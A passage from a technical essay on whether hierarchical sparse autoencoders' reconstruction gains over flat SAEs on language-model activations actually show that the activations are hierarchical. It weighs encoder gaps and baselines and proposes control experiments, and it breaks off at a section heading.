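Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first returns $(1.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second returns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first dictionary has a distortion of 0.037 for a target that picks out the first activation and 0 for a target that picks out the second. For the second dictionary, these two values are swapped. Deshpande proves that such pairs exist for every $\lambda>0$, so squared error and L0 together can't determine which readouts a dictionary preserves.

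Deshpande then trained flat BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with an added penalty on this distortion. In three pairs of runs, these SAEs had 10.6% to 11.4% less distortion than ordinary SAEs trained from the same starting weights on the same tokens in the same order, and their squared error was equal or slightly lower. The new SAEs did clearly better on 67% to 69% of the random targets tested and clearly worse on 9% to 10%.

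In a synthetic experiment, Deshpande also gave extra weight to one chosen set of weak features. This cut the distortion of readouts for that set by 25%, with no observed loss of reconstruction accuracy. A flat dictionary could in principle favour readouts for general categories like "animal" in the same way, without having a latent for any of them.

### What a downstream win adds

If a hierarchical dictionary has lower downstream loss than a flat one, its reconstruction preserves more of the information that the later layers use to predict text. Downstream loss is more relevant to the network than squared error, and a lower loss is evidence that the H-SAE or the Tree SAE didn't improve reconstruction only in details that don't affect the network's output. It doesn't show that the later layers use a parent–child relation, because they receive only the sum $\hat{x}$.

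In the animal example, a dictionary with a parent and a child latent and one in which the child has fully absorbed the parent both send $v_A+v_B$ to the next layer for a bird. All later activations, predictions and downstream scores are therefore identical, so downstream loss can't be used to tell whether a dictionary has kept the correct hierarchy or lost it to absorption.

Good downstream scores don't require well-learned atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs whose random atoms could change only slightly during training closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes did better. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs and regard the frontier between L0 and downstream loss as "necessary but not sufficient". On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on that frontier at low L0, but had the best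 results on five of the eight evaluations at typical L0 values.

To learn whether the network uses the hierarchy, researchers would have to change the latents separately and check which predictions change. For example, they could swap "bird" for "fish" while leaving "animal" alone. One evaluation in the suite already tries to change attributes of cities separately, such as making the network treat Paris as a Japanese city while still answering that people there speak French. But neither country nor language is a more specific version of the other.

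### Other text and other training runs

Held-out activations usually come from the same kind of text as the training set. Less familiar text is a harder test, because a gate learned from a coincidence in the training corpus can fail there. The H-SAE that placed "Stanford" under "Bay Area" might do well on encyclopedia articles about universities. In a novel about a man named Stanford, the parent may be inactive, and the gate would then block a child that a flat dictionary could use. If the hierarchical dictionary keeps its lead on new subjects, in source code and at later positions in long documents, accidental parents become a less likely explanation for that lead. Position matters because, as Braun and colleagues note, earlier researchers found that SAEs trained on short contexts failed to generalise to longer ones.

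Averages over ordinary text can hide such failures. Deshpande's SAEs had 1% to 3% lower KL divergence than their ordinary counterparts on fresh web text. But on prompts where the network has to choose the correct name from two, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with Deshpande's SAEs in all three SAE pairs.

Deshpande's confidence intervals come from resampling the test data for one trained pair at a time, so they don't include the effect of a different starting point. Across the three pairs trained from different starting points, the reductions in distortion were 10.61%, 11.38% and 10.84%, a spread far smaller than the reductions themselves. The gaps in variance explained between Luo and colleagues' hierarchical and flat dictionaries were at most 0.002, and a similar set of paired runs would be needed to tell whether gaps of that size consistently favor one type of dictionary.

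Researchers should compare the learned atoms across runs as well as the errors. Braun and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs learned similar atoms across random seeds, as did end-to-end SAEs that were also trained to match later-layer activations. Purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different atoms from seed to seed, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions. For a hierarchical dictionary, researchers can match the latents of two runs and count the parent–child links that occur in both.

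## Gains from optimisation and from stronger encoders

A hierarchical dictionary with the same number of atoms and the same L0 as a flat one can reconstruct better only if its atoms are better or its encoder finds better codes. To see why, take any trained dictionary with atoms $D$ and total error $E$. Let $e^*(D)$ be the error that its atoms would give if every activation received the best possible code at that L0, with no gate. Then

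$$E=F_{\text{flat}}(k)+\underbrace{\big(e^*(D)-F_{\text{flat}}(k)\big)}_{A}+\underbrace{\big(E-e^*(D)\big)}_{G}.$$

The first part is the lowest error that any atoms could reach. $A$ is the cost of imperfect atoms. $G$ is the encoder gap, the extra error that arises because the encoder doesn't find the best code for the atoms it has. In a gated dictionary, $G$ also includes whatever the gate costs. The first part is the same for both dictionaries, so the hierarchical one leads by

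$$E_{\text{flat}}-E_{\text{tree}}=(A_{\text{flat}}-A_{\text{tree}})+(G_{\text{flat}}-G_{\text{tree}}).$$

Both bracketed terms can be positive on data with no hierarchy. If the hierarchical dictionary also has more atoms, the first part differs too, and that difference alone can give it a lead.

### Better atoms from easier training

The simplest way to get better atoms is to keep more of them in use. In a TopK SAE, a latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. A latent that drops out of the top $k$ early in training may never return. In Luo and colleagues' flat SAEs, going from 8,192 to 16,384 latents raised variance explained from 0.684 to 0.712. At that rate, a dictionary with 20% dead latents would lose about 0.009 in variance explained, several times the largest difference between their flat and hierarchical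 dictionaries.

Extra loss terms can prevent some of this waste, depending on their design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many nearly dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs at low L0, even with the usual auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents on the error left by the whole dictionary. But the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation alone and leave a much larger error, so dead latents among them need a different training target. Training each nested dictionary's dead latents on that dictionary's own error left fewer of them dead and improved the SAE, using the same activations.

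Coarse-to-fine training may also help. A nested loss makes a small group of latents useful early in training, and the others can then fit what remains. *Sparse but Wrong* showed with its L0 schedules that the training path can matter even without a nested loss or a gate.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows how far flat training can end up from the true features. The synthetic data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in some settings up to 128 of them could occur only with a parent. The SAEs were the older kind, which penalises the sum of the codes. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that the best dictionary merges a child with its parent, so one might expect either correct atoms or merged ones.

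In 200 training runs, Plascencia found no complete recovery of the features and no merged atoms by the study's definition. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's cosine similarity to its closest atom was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Doubling the number of updates changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs with the more usual minibatch training also produced neither.

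The good reconstruction is less surprising given how many latents were active. With half of the possible pairs nested, about 6 features were present on an average input, while the SAEs with 256 latents had between 75 and 122 active, counting very weak activity. That is more than the 64 coordinates of the activation, and an SAE can rebuild almost anything with so many directions available. A TopK SAE limited to 6 active latents couldn't use this many, but Plascencia didn't test one.

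The result also limits what we can infer from theories about the best possible dictionary, including the nesting argument. That argument shows that a flat dictionary *could* do at least as well as a gated one, but not that ordinary training will find such a dictionary. Plascencia does not conclude that the optimiser failed, because the two-feature theory assumes ideal codes but the experiment used a learned encoder.

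### The encoder gap

A small example shows why an ordinary encoder can't always find the right code. Consider a dictionary with four atoms in three dimensions, where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ point along the axes and $d_4=(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. If every activation is a sum of two of these atoms with varying positive strengths, a code with two active latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly.

The encoder gives latent 4 the score $w^{\top}x+c$. When features 1 and 4 are present, this score should equal the strength of feature 4, however strong feature 1 is. So $w$ must be perpendicular to $d_1$, and by the same reasoning to $d_2$ and $d_3$. But only the zero vector is perpendicular to all three axes, and a latent with $w=0$ can't respond to anything. A TopK cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps the same linear scores.

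In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version. If features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active at once, an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity cannot recover every code, even where a better algorithm could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving each input separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

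Matching pursuit reduces the gap but doesn't always remove it. On the activation $d_1+d_4$, it picks the correct two atoms but leaves a squared error of 0.22 after two steps, because it sets the first strength too high and doesn't go back to correct it.

A gate makes the encoder slightly more expressive in a different way. An ordinary latent becomes active when one score passes a threshold, but a gated child becomes active only when two scores pass. If an unrelated feature often triggers the child, a "parent" that responds to the same concept through a different encoder row can block many of these false activations. The parent then serves as a second detector for the child's concept rather than representing a more general category.

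#### How large the gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the features' true strengths and the matching latents' codes, where 1 is perfect. When they trained the encoders to predict the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. With the true atoms fixed, a network with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and optimising the code separately for each input did best. The gap was even larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

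They then trained three flat dictionaries with 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens, using activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% |

The two-layer encoder had about 10% lower reconstruction error than the one-layer encoder with 13% fewer active latents, although twice as many of its latents were dead. It had over 11 times as many parameters, so the comparison isn't at equal compute. The iterative solver's result is harder to compare because its L0 depends on a threshold for ignoring tiny codes and the researchers hadn't optimised the solver for this scale.

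The two-layer SAE's latents were also easier for a language model to explain, with a median score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the other two. So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make latents less interpretable, which some researchers had feared it would.

#### During training or afterwards

The effect of a stronger encoder depends on whether it is used during or after training. In the synthetic experiment where O'Neill and colleagues had to learn both atoms and codes, replacing the SAE's encoder with an optimiser after training hardly changed the final score. Sparse coding, which solves for each code during training, scored over 10% higher and also learned better atoms.

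*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a harder test, in which features appeared in combinations absent from the training data. An iterative solver recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true atoms, but not when given an SAE's atoms, because many of those pointed in substantially wrong directions. Sparse coding learned better atoms in small problems, but it also failed when there were many features.

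Both studies suggest that much of the harm from a weak encoder comes from learning worse atoms during training. Changing the encoder used in training can therefore change $A$ as well as $G$ in the decomposition above. If a hierarchical dictionary has better atoms, its encoder may be the reason.

### Better reconstruction without the true features

SynthSAEBench directly tests whether a stronger encoder's lower error comes from finding the right features. On its standard data, matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs but did poorly at matching the true features and detecting when they were present. The matching-pursuit SAEs had no dead latents in any setting, so using the whole dictionary didn't guarantee correct atoms either.

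To find out where the extra accuracy came from, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features, 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As overlap increased, the other four designs explained less variance, as one would expect from a harder problem. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their atoms and latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs use accidental overlap between features to reduce reconstruction error.

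A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Each step of matching pursuit removes a share of the remaining error equal to the squared cosine between the remainder and the chosen atom. Among 4,096 random atoms, the best match to an arbitrary vector has a squared cosine of about 0.05 in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.009 in 1,536. So each step can remove several times as much of any remainder in the smaller space, whether or not the chosen atom is a real feature. Learned atoms aren't random, but they can benefit from the same effect.

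These data contain trees, so the experiment doesn't test data without a hierarchy. But the trees stayed the same while the variance explained by the matching-pursuit SAEs rose, so more hierarchy can't have caused the rise. These SAEs also explained the most variance when the researchers changed the correlations between features, the frequency of features and the depth of the trees.

Reconstruction and recovery don't always disagree. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports its own runs on SynthSAEBench, where recovery is the average cosine between true features and their closest atoms:

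| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here the designs rank almost identically on the two measures. The Matryoshka SAE comes last on both, although it had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs. The two studies measured recovery slightly differently and used different L0 values. Their training also differed, as these runs reused settings from another synthetic dataset, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adapted the auxiliary loss to the Matryoshka design. Given this reversal, results from one set of training choices are not enough to judge a design.

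### Frontier gains from flat designs

Flat SAEs have repeatedly improved the frontier by at least as much as the gains reported for hierarchical ones. One of the clearest examples is the Gated SAE from *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), in which each latent has its own gate and there are no parent or child latents.

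The older penalty on the sum of the codes also shrinks codes that should stay large. A Gated SAE uses one score to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength, and it applies the penalty only to the first. The two scores share a direction in activation space, so this adds only two parameters per latent. An extra loss term trains the first set of scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder.

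Across activations from a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs had a better frontier than the older design at every site tested. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same downstream loss. The baseline had 50% more latents to offset the extra compute needed to train a Gated SAE, so the Gated SAEs' advantage can't come from having more latents.

To find the cause of the gain, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only new scales and thresholds, which corrected the codes that were too small. This closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the gain came from better encoder directions and atoms. Letting the extra loss change the decoder made the results worse, and giving the two scores separate directions, which makes the encoder more expressive, didn't help. The details of training therefore mattered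 more here than the encoder's expressiveness.

Raters who didn't know which design each feature came from scored the Gated SAE's features an average of 0.13 higher than the other design's on a scale from 0 to 2, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the improved reconstruction doesn't establish that the latents are more interpretable.

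Other flat designs soon improved reconstruction further. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) reported that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations better than Gated and TopK SAEs at a given sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed about equally well on SynthSAEBench. Nobody took these improvements as evidence of a new kind of structure in the activations.

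#### Switch SAEs

The Switch SAE is the closest flat relative of the H-SAE. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents among several small "expert" SAEs. A router scores the experts for each activation and sends it to the highest-scoring one, so the other experts do no work. With $N$ experts, $M$ atoms in total and activations of $d$ dimensions, the cost per activation is proportional to

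$$\frac{2Md}{N}\quad\text{instead of}\quad 2Md.$$

Eight experts with 24,576 latents each therefore use about as much compute as one ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents, but they provide 196,608 atoms. As in the H-SAE, a first choice determines which small dictionary an activation can use. Unlike the H-SAE's parents, the router has no atoms of its own, and it selects only one expert.

Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small activations from about 820 million tokens. At equal compute, the Switch SAE had a better frontier than TopK on both squared error and downstream loss, and it could often match TopK's squared error with about a tenth of the compute. At equal width, it did worse than TopK. Across 13 sites in two language models, the Switch SAE with eight experts never explained more variance than TopK. It scored 0.955 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.961 for TopK, and 0.733 on the outputs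 of one GPT-2 layer, compared with 0.782.

The nesting argument predicts this. With the number of atoms fixed, the router only forbids combinations of latents, but with compute fixed, it also makes room for more atoms, which can more than make up for the restriction. The direction of the result can therefore change with what the researchers hold fixed, even with the same activations and design.

The experts didn't divide the features neatly into families. Encoder rows from the same expert clustered together, but the atoms were more diffuse. About 5% to 10% of atoms had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAE. Even the clustered encoder rows are weak evidence of categories, because each expert learns to encode only the part of activation space that the router sends to it.

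Set beside the hierarchical results, the effect sizes look like this:

| Design | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Without parent–child latents* | | |
| Gated SAE | Penalty method, 50% wider | About half the L0 at equal downstream loss, at many sites |
| Two-layer encoder | One-layer encoder, equal width | 10% lower error with 13% lower L0 |
| End-to-end training | Ordinary SAE | L0 of 27.5 instead of 69.4 at similar downstream loss |
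| Switch SAE | TopK | Often equal error with a tenth of the compute |
| *Hierarchical* | | |
| H-SAE, 64 children per parent | TopK | Equal error with a quarter of the compute |
| HSAE | Separate flat SAEs, equal width | Variance explained within 0.002 |
| Matryoshka, L0 = 40 | BatchTopK, equal width | 70% of variance explained instead of 72% |

The studies used different models and measures, so only the rough sizes of their gains are comparable. Still, a gain about the size of the H-SAE's is not unusual for a design without parent and child latents. This raises the probability of a win on data that are *not* hierarchical in the odds formula from the start, which makes a win weaker evidence of hierarchy. Selective publication probably raises that probability further, because researchers have more reason to publish a new design when it beats the baseline.

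### Diagnostic experiments

Researchers can find out which of these explanations is right for a particular hierarchical dictionary. Four experiments would separate most of them.

#### Give both dictionaries the same solver

The first experiment removes the encoders and compares the atoms alone:

1. Freeze the atoms and offsets of both dictionaries, and scale every atom to length 1. For an H-SAE, write out each child as a full-length vector first.
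2. Discard both encoders and the gate.
3. On the same held-out activations, let one strong solver choose up to $k$ atoms from each dictionary and fit their strengths.
4. Repeat for several values of $k$, and with a second solver.

With a perfect solver, the difference in error would equal $A_{\text{flat}}-A_{\text{tree}}$. If the hierarchical dictionary's lead disappears, its advantage came from the encoder. If the lead remains, the hierarchical dictionary's atoms are better for sparse reconstruction. If the lead grows, the gate or the encoder had been preventing good atoms from being used well.

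No solver is perfect at this scale, since there are about $10^{99}$ ways to choose 32 atoms from 16,384. A second solver matters because the first may suit one dictionary better than the other. For example, matching pursuit would give an advantage to atoms trained with it.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024 preprint) reports this experiment for two flat designs. With the same solver, Gated SAEs had better atoms than ordinary SAEs when both were trained at low L0. But ordinary SAEs often had better atoms when trained at a higher L0, and the best one (trained at an L0 of about 99) was comparable to the best Gated SAE (trained at about 20). The solver also improved less on the Gated SAE's encoder than on the ordinary SAE's, which suggests that the Gated SAE had a smaller encoder gap. A test of a hierarchical dictionary should therefore include flat dictionaries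 trained at several L0 values, not only at the one used for the comparison.

#### Start flat training from the hierarchical solution

The second experiment tests whether flat training would keep the better solution if it started there. This is easiest with a Matryoshka SAE, because it has the same encoder and decoder architecture as a flat SAE. Researchers would copy all its weights, drop the nested loss terms and continue training on the full reconstruction alone.

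A gated dictionary needs an intermediate step because a one-layer encoder can't reproduce the gate exactly. The researchers would first freeze the atoms and train a new flat encoder for them, with the same L0 as before. Then they would let the atoms change too. The original flat and hierarchical dictionaries should get the same amount of additional training, or the new one would have an unfair advantage.

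If the error stays at the hierarchical dictionary's level or falls below it, the flat design could represent an equally good solution, but its usual training didn't find it. If the error rises as soon as the gate is removed and the new encoder can't reduce it again, the encoder gap is the likelier cause. The next thing to try would then be a flat SAE with a stronger encoder.

The parent–child pairs are also worth tracking during flat training. If parents become inactive on their children's inputs while the error falls, the training is replacing the hierarchy with absorption, which would confirm that the hierarchical code wasn't the source of the low error.

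*Sparse but Wrong* includes a small version of this experiment, with known features instead of a hierarchical dictionary. An SAE there started from the correct atoms and moved away from them during training. Starting from a good dictionary is therefore informative even if training moves the SAE away from it.

#### Tune the flat baseline equally

The third experiment tunes the flat baseline with as many trials as the new design, varying the learning rate, starting weights, auxiliary losses and L0 schedule. Researchers should choose the best settings on one set of activations and report the error on another.

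Tuning one design more than another can create a lead by itself. Suppose that variance explained varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that both designs have the same average. The best of 20 settings will be about 0.009 above that average, so a researcher who tries 20 settings for the new design and one for the baseline should expect the new design to lead by about 0.009.

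The baseline should also get any training aid that doesn't depend on the hierarchy. For the Tree SAE, the baseline could be a flat SAE that regularly restarts its dead latents where the error is large. If that closes the gap, the gain from reassigning children came from restarting latents rather than from the tree.

Some existing comparisons partly control for differences in training. Bussmann and colleagues trained their flat and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data in the same order, and the Gated SAE and its baseline used the same training compute. However, neither condition guarantees that the SAEs being compared were equally tuned.

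#### Repeat the comparison over seeds

Finally, researchers should train several pairs of dictionaries and report the average difference and its spread. Each pair should use a different random seed, and both dictionaries in a pair should see the data in the same order. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends several seeds for any new design where that is feasible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds for each L0, and for most designs the spread was too small to see in their plots. Language-model benchmarks for interpretability are much noisier, so a handful of seeds may be enough to establish a difference in reconstruction but not one in absorption.

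Agreement between seeds doesn't show that training found the best solution. In each of Plascencia's ten settings, 20 different starting points led to nearly the same loss, and none of the 200 runs recovered the true dictionary. A flat baseline could also reach nearly the same loss from every seed and still miss the best solution each time. Repeating training with different seeds can show that a hierarchical dictionary's lead is reliable, but finding the cause of that lead requires the solver, the warm start and the tuned baseline.

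## What the comparison would show on data without a hierarchy

The solver, the warm start, the tuned baseline and the repeated seeds all use the network's own activations. They can help explain a hierarchical dictionary's lead, but premise 3 depends on how the same flat and hierarchical dictionaries would compare on activations with no hierarchy. If they would match there too, a match on real activations is almost no evidence of hierarchy.

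### How much a match can tell us

The odds formula from the start multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result on hierarchical data divided by its probability on other data. Suppose a dictionary with a loose gate would match a flat one 85% of the time on hierarchical activations and 80% of the time on others. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a match raises the probability of a hierarchy from 50% to 51.5%. Matches at ten layers would raise it to 65% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same loose gate could cause every match.

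The philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would probably have agreed less if the claim were false. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, but her criterion also depends on how likely the result would be if the claim were false, which is the unknown denominator of the likelihood ratio. In the example, a false claim of hierarchy would fail the test only 20% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of hierarchy.

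"Not hierarchical" covers many kinds of data, and the denominator is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each kind is. With more invented numbers:

| Data without a hierarchy | Weight | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured noise | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sparse, independent features | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Sparse features that group by topic, without nesting | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The average is 0.80. Noise has little weight in it, because nobody seriously thinks a language model's activations are noise. Even if a hierarchical dictionary failed badly on noise, the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1.

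To estimate the denominator, researchers can train both dictionaries on control data and compare the cost of the tree,

$$C(\text{data})=E_{\text{tree}}(\text{data})-E_{\text{flat}}(\text{data}),$$

where $E$ is the share of variance left unexplained. The evidence for a hierarchy is then $C(\text{control})-C(\text{real})$, the extra cost on the control. If the hierarchical dictionary has a better encoder that lowers its error equally on both data sets, the subtraction removes that advantage. It may not remove all of it, since encoder gains can depend on the data, as matching pursuit's did on SynthSAEBench.

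The comparison also depends on whether increases in error are measured in absolute or relative terms. Increases from 0.25 to 0.26 and from 0.70 to 0.71 are equal in absolute terms, but the first adds 4% to the error and the second 1.4%. Researchers should choose between the two measures before they see the results.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published flat and hierarchical frontiers on control data of this kind. The closest evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

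### Activations of a randomly initialised network

One control keeps the text and the network's architecture but replaces the learned weights with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained flat TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on activations from five versions of each model:

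- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "dog" have nothing in common.

On most measures, including variance explained and how well a language model could explain the latents, the three randomised models were closer to the trained model than to the version with random token vectors. Explanations for the smallest randomised models scored relatively low, but the gap was narrower for larger models. So flat SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well, and have explainable latents, even when the network has learned nothing.

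Heap and colleagues found that in the trained models, latents from later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. In the randomised models, they mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks". A randomised network should therefore have few general concepts to serve as parents. If a gated dictionary still matched a flat one on the randomised network's activations, the match would have little to do with learned concepts.

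It could still have something to do with concepts in the text. Heap and colleagues point out that a random layer preserves sparse structure in its input. If $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise},$$

which has new feature directions but the same code $z$. If every input with "bird" also had "animal" before the multiplication, it still does afterwards. This control therefore can't separate a gate that fits almost any data from a hierarchy that the network inherits from its input, especially if the researchers keep the trained word vectors.

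A random network can also make data look sparser. Heap and colleagues generated toy inputs that each combined about 5 of 512 features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. Flat SAEs had a much better frontier on the toy inputs than on the Gaussian data. Passing both data sets through a random two-layer network removed most of this gap. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network, although that experiment used only one seed. For a fair comparison with activations from deep in a network, control data should therefore pass through similar layers, since raw noise may be harder to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to learning.

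### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A stricter Gaussian control matches the full covariance of the activations, which preserves the variance in every direction and the correlation between every pair of coordinates. It removes the sparse features, so there are no bird or animal features to occur together.

If a hierarchical dictionary outperformed a flat one by as much on Gaussian data as on real activations, that would seriously weaken the inference from a better frontier to hierarchical activations. A smaller advantage on Gaussian data would strengthen the inference much less, because the cause might be the lack of sparse features rather than the lack of a hierarchy.

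Matching the covariance may also preserve part of the hierarchy that the control is meant to remove. The coarse-to-fine axes that Nava and Wyart found among word vectors depend only on the covariance, so the Gaussian copy would keep them. The copy is therefore a reasonable control for hierarchy in the statistical sense but not in the geometric sense.

### Sparse data with the links cut

A better control keeps the sparse features and breaks only the relations between them. One way to make it is to train a flat SAE on real activations, shuffle each latent's codes across tokens independently, and decode the result:

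$$\tilde{x}_t=b+\sum_i z_i\big(x_{\pi_i(t)}\big)\,d_i .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a separate random reordering of the tokens for each latent $i$. The atoms, the frequency of each latent, the distribution of its strengths and the average L0 all stay the same. But "corgi" now occurs with "dog" no more often than chance would predict.

Shuffling removes every kind of co-occurrence, not only nesting. For example, words about cooking no longer occur together, and a tree could have exploited that co-occurrence too. The control also carries over the flat SAE's mistakes. If the SAE had absorbed "animal" into "bird", the shuffled data would be built from the merged atom.

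With synthetic data, the experimenter can cut the links directly, but must keep the frequencies the same. In Plascencia's data, each feature occurs on 1 input in 32 without nesting. A child nested under a parent occurs only when two 1-in-32 events coincide, which happens on 1 input in 1,024. When every feature is in a nested pair, the average number of features per input falls from 8 to 4.1. Plascencia warns that any apparent effect of nesting could therefore be an effect of rarity, and calls for a control with matched frequencies.

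In the synthetic tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a parent is active on 20% of inputs, and each of its children is active on 20% of those, or 4% overall. A matched control would activate each child on a random 4% of inputs, whether or not the parent is active. Running the same dictionaries on both versions would estimate the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

The nearest existing result comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses synthetic data with independent features and therefore no hierarchy. At L0 = 20, flat BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs both explained about 67% of the variance when all 3,200 features were equally common, and about 71% when some were much more common than others. This shows that the two designs can match on data without a hierarchy, although the result covers only one L0, and a Matryoshka SAE has a nested loss rather than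 a gate.

In the same researchers' runs on SynthSAEBench, whose data do contain trees, the Matryoshka SAE explained 2.6 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK at $k=20$. For this design, a match may therefore be less likely on hierarchical data than on data without a hierarchy, which would put the likelihood ratio below 1. This agrees with the argument that absorption gives a flat SAE an advantage only if there are parents and children to merge. But the two data sets also differ in dimensions, number of features and correlations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

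### The same dictionary with random parents

Researchers could also randomise the tree while keeping the real activations, the number of atoms and the architecture fixed. This would change only which latent each child depends on.

The obvious approach, shuffling the small dictionaries among the parents, doesn't work in Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE. Before training, nothing makes a particular small dictionary suit a particular parent, so shuffling only changes their labels. Shuffling them after training and then retraining everything wouldn't help much either, because the small dictionaries would adapt to their new parents.

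A useful version has to freeze the atoms:

1. Take the atoms from a flat dictionary, so that they haven't adapted to any tree.
2. Choose the parent–child links using one half of the activations.
3. Make many random trees with the same number of children per parent. Replace each parent only with latents that are about equally active.
4. Train a new gated encoder for each tree, keeping the atoms frozen, and compare the errors on the other half.

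If the chosen links were no better than random ones, the chosen tree would have a 1% chance of getting a lower error than all 99 random trees. Freezing the atoms makes it practical to run this many trials.

The third step matters because a parent that is active on most inputs hardly restricts when its children can be active. The root of Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE is always active, so it doesn't restrict its children at all. Anyone running a random-parent test on that model should report the results for the gated latents separately.

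For rare parents, the random trees may be too easy to beat. Suppose a parent is active on 1% of tokens and its true child only on some of those. A random parent that is equally active but unrelated to the child would have its gate open on only 1% of the tokens where the child should be active. Almost any link based on co-occurrence would do better, including the one between time expressions and political parties. The test can show that the links carry information about the activations, but not that they connect general concepts to specific ones.

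A harder control would choose false parents with the same coverage as the true ones. "Republican" could go under the latent for time expressions, and "corgi" under an unrelated latent that is active on the same tokens as "dog". If these trees reconstruct as well as the original, the frontier depends on co-occurrence, not meaning.

Direct measures of hierarchy also need a comparison with random parents, because meaningless links don't score zero. Grandien and colleagues count how often a child is more specific than its parent. They judge a latent's specificity by the similarity of the inputs that activate it. With randomly ordered pairs, the expected score is 50%. For two unrelated latents, coverage equals the fraction of tokens on which the parent is active, so a parent active on 20% of tokens scores 20% by chance.

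### A constraint that is not a tree

A tree might do better than random trees because it groups latents that occur together, whether or not any of them is more general than the rest. Researchers can control for this with an equally restrictive design that has no parents, such as the one Fel and colleagues studied, in which the directions in each block switch on and off together. They could make the two designs equally restrictive by matching the number of combinations of active latents that each allows. If the blocks worsen the reconstruction–sparsity frontier as little as the tree does, the activations have groups but not necessarily levels. If the blocks worsen it more, something other than a tree could still explain the difference, because two constraints can rule out the same number of combinations but very different ones.

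No published experiment seems to have done this for a gated dictionary, but two studies have measured what arbitrary constraints on the *atoms* cost.

#### Atoms confined to a random mask

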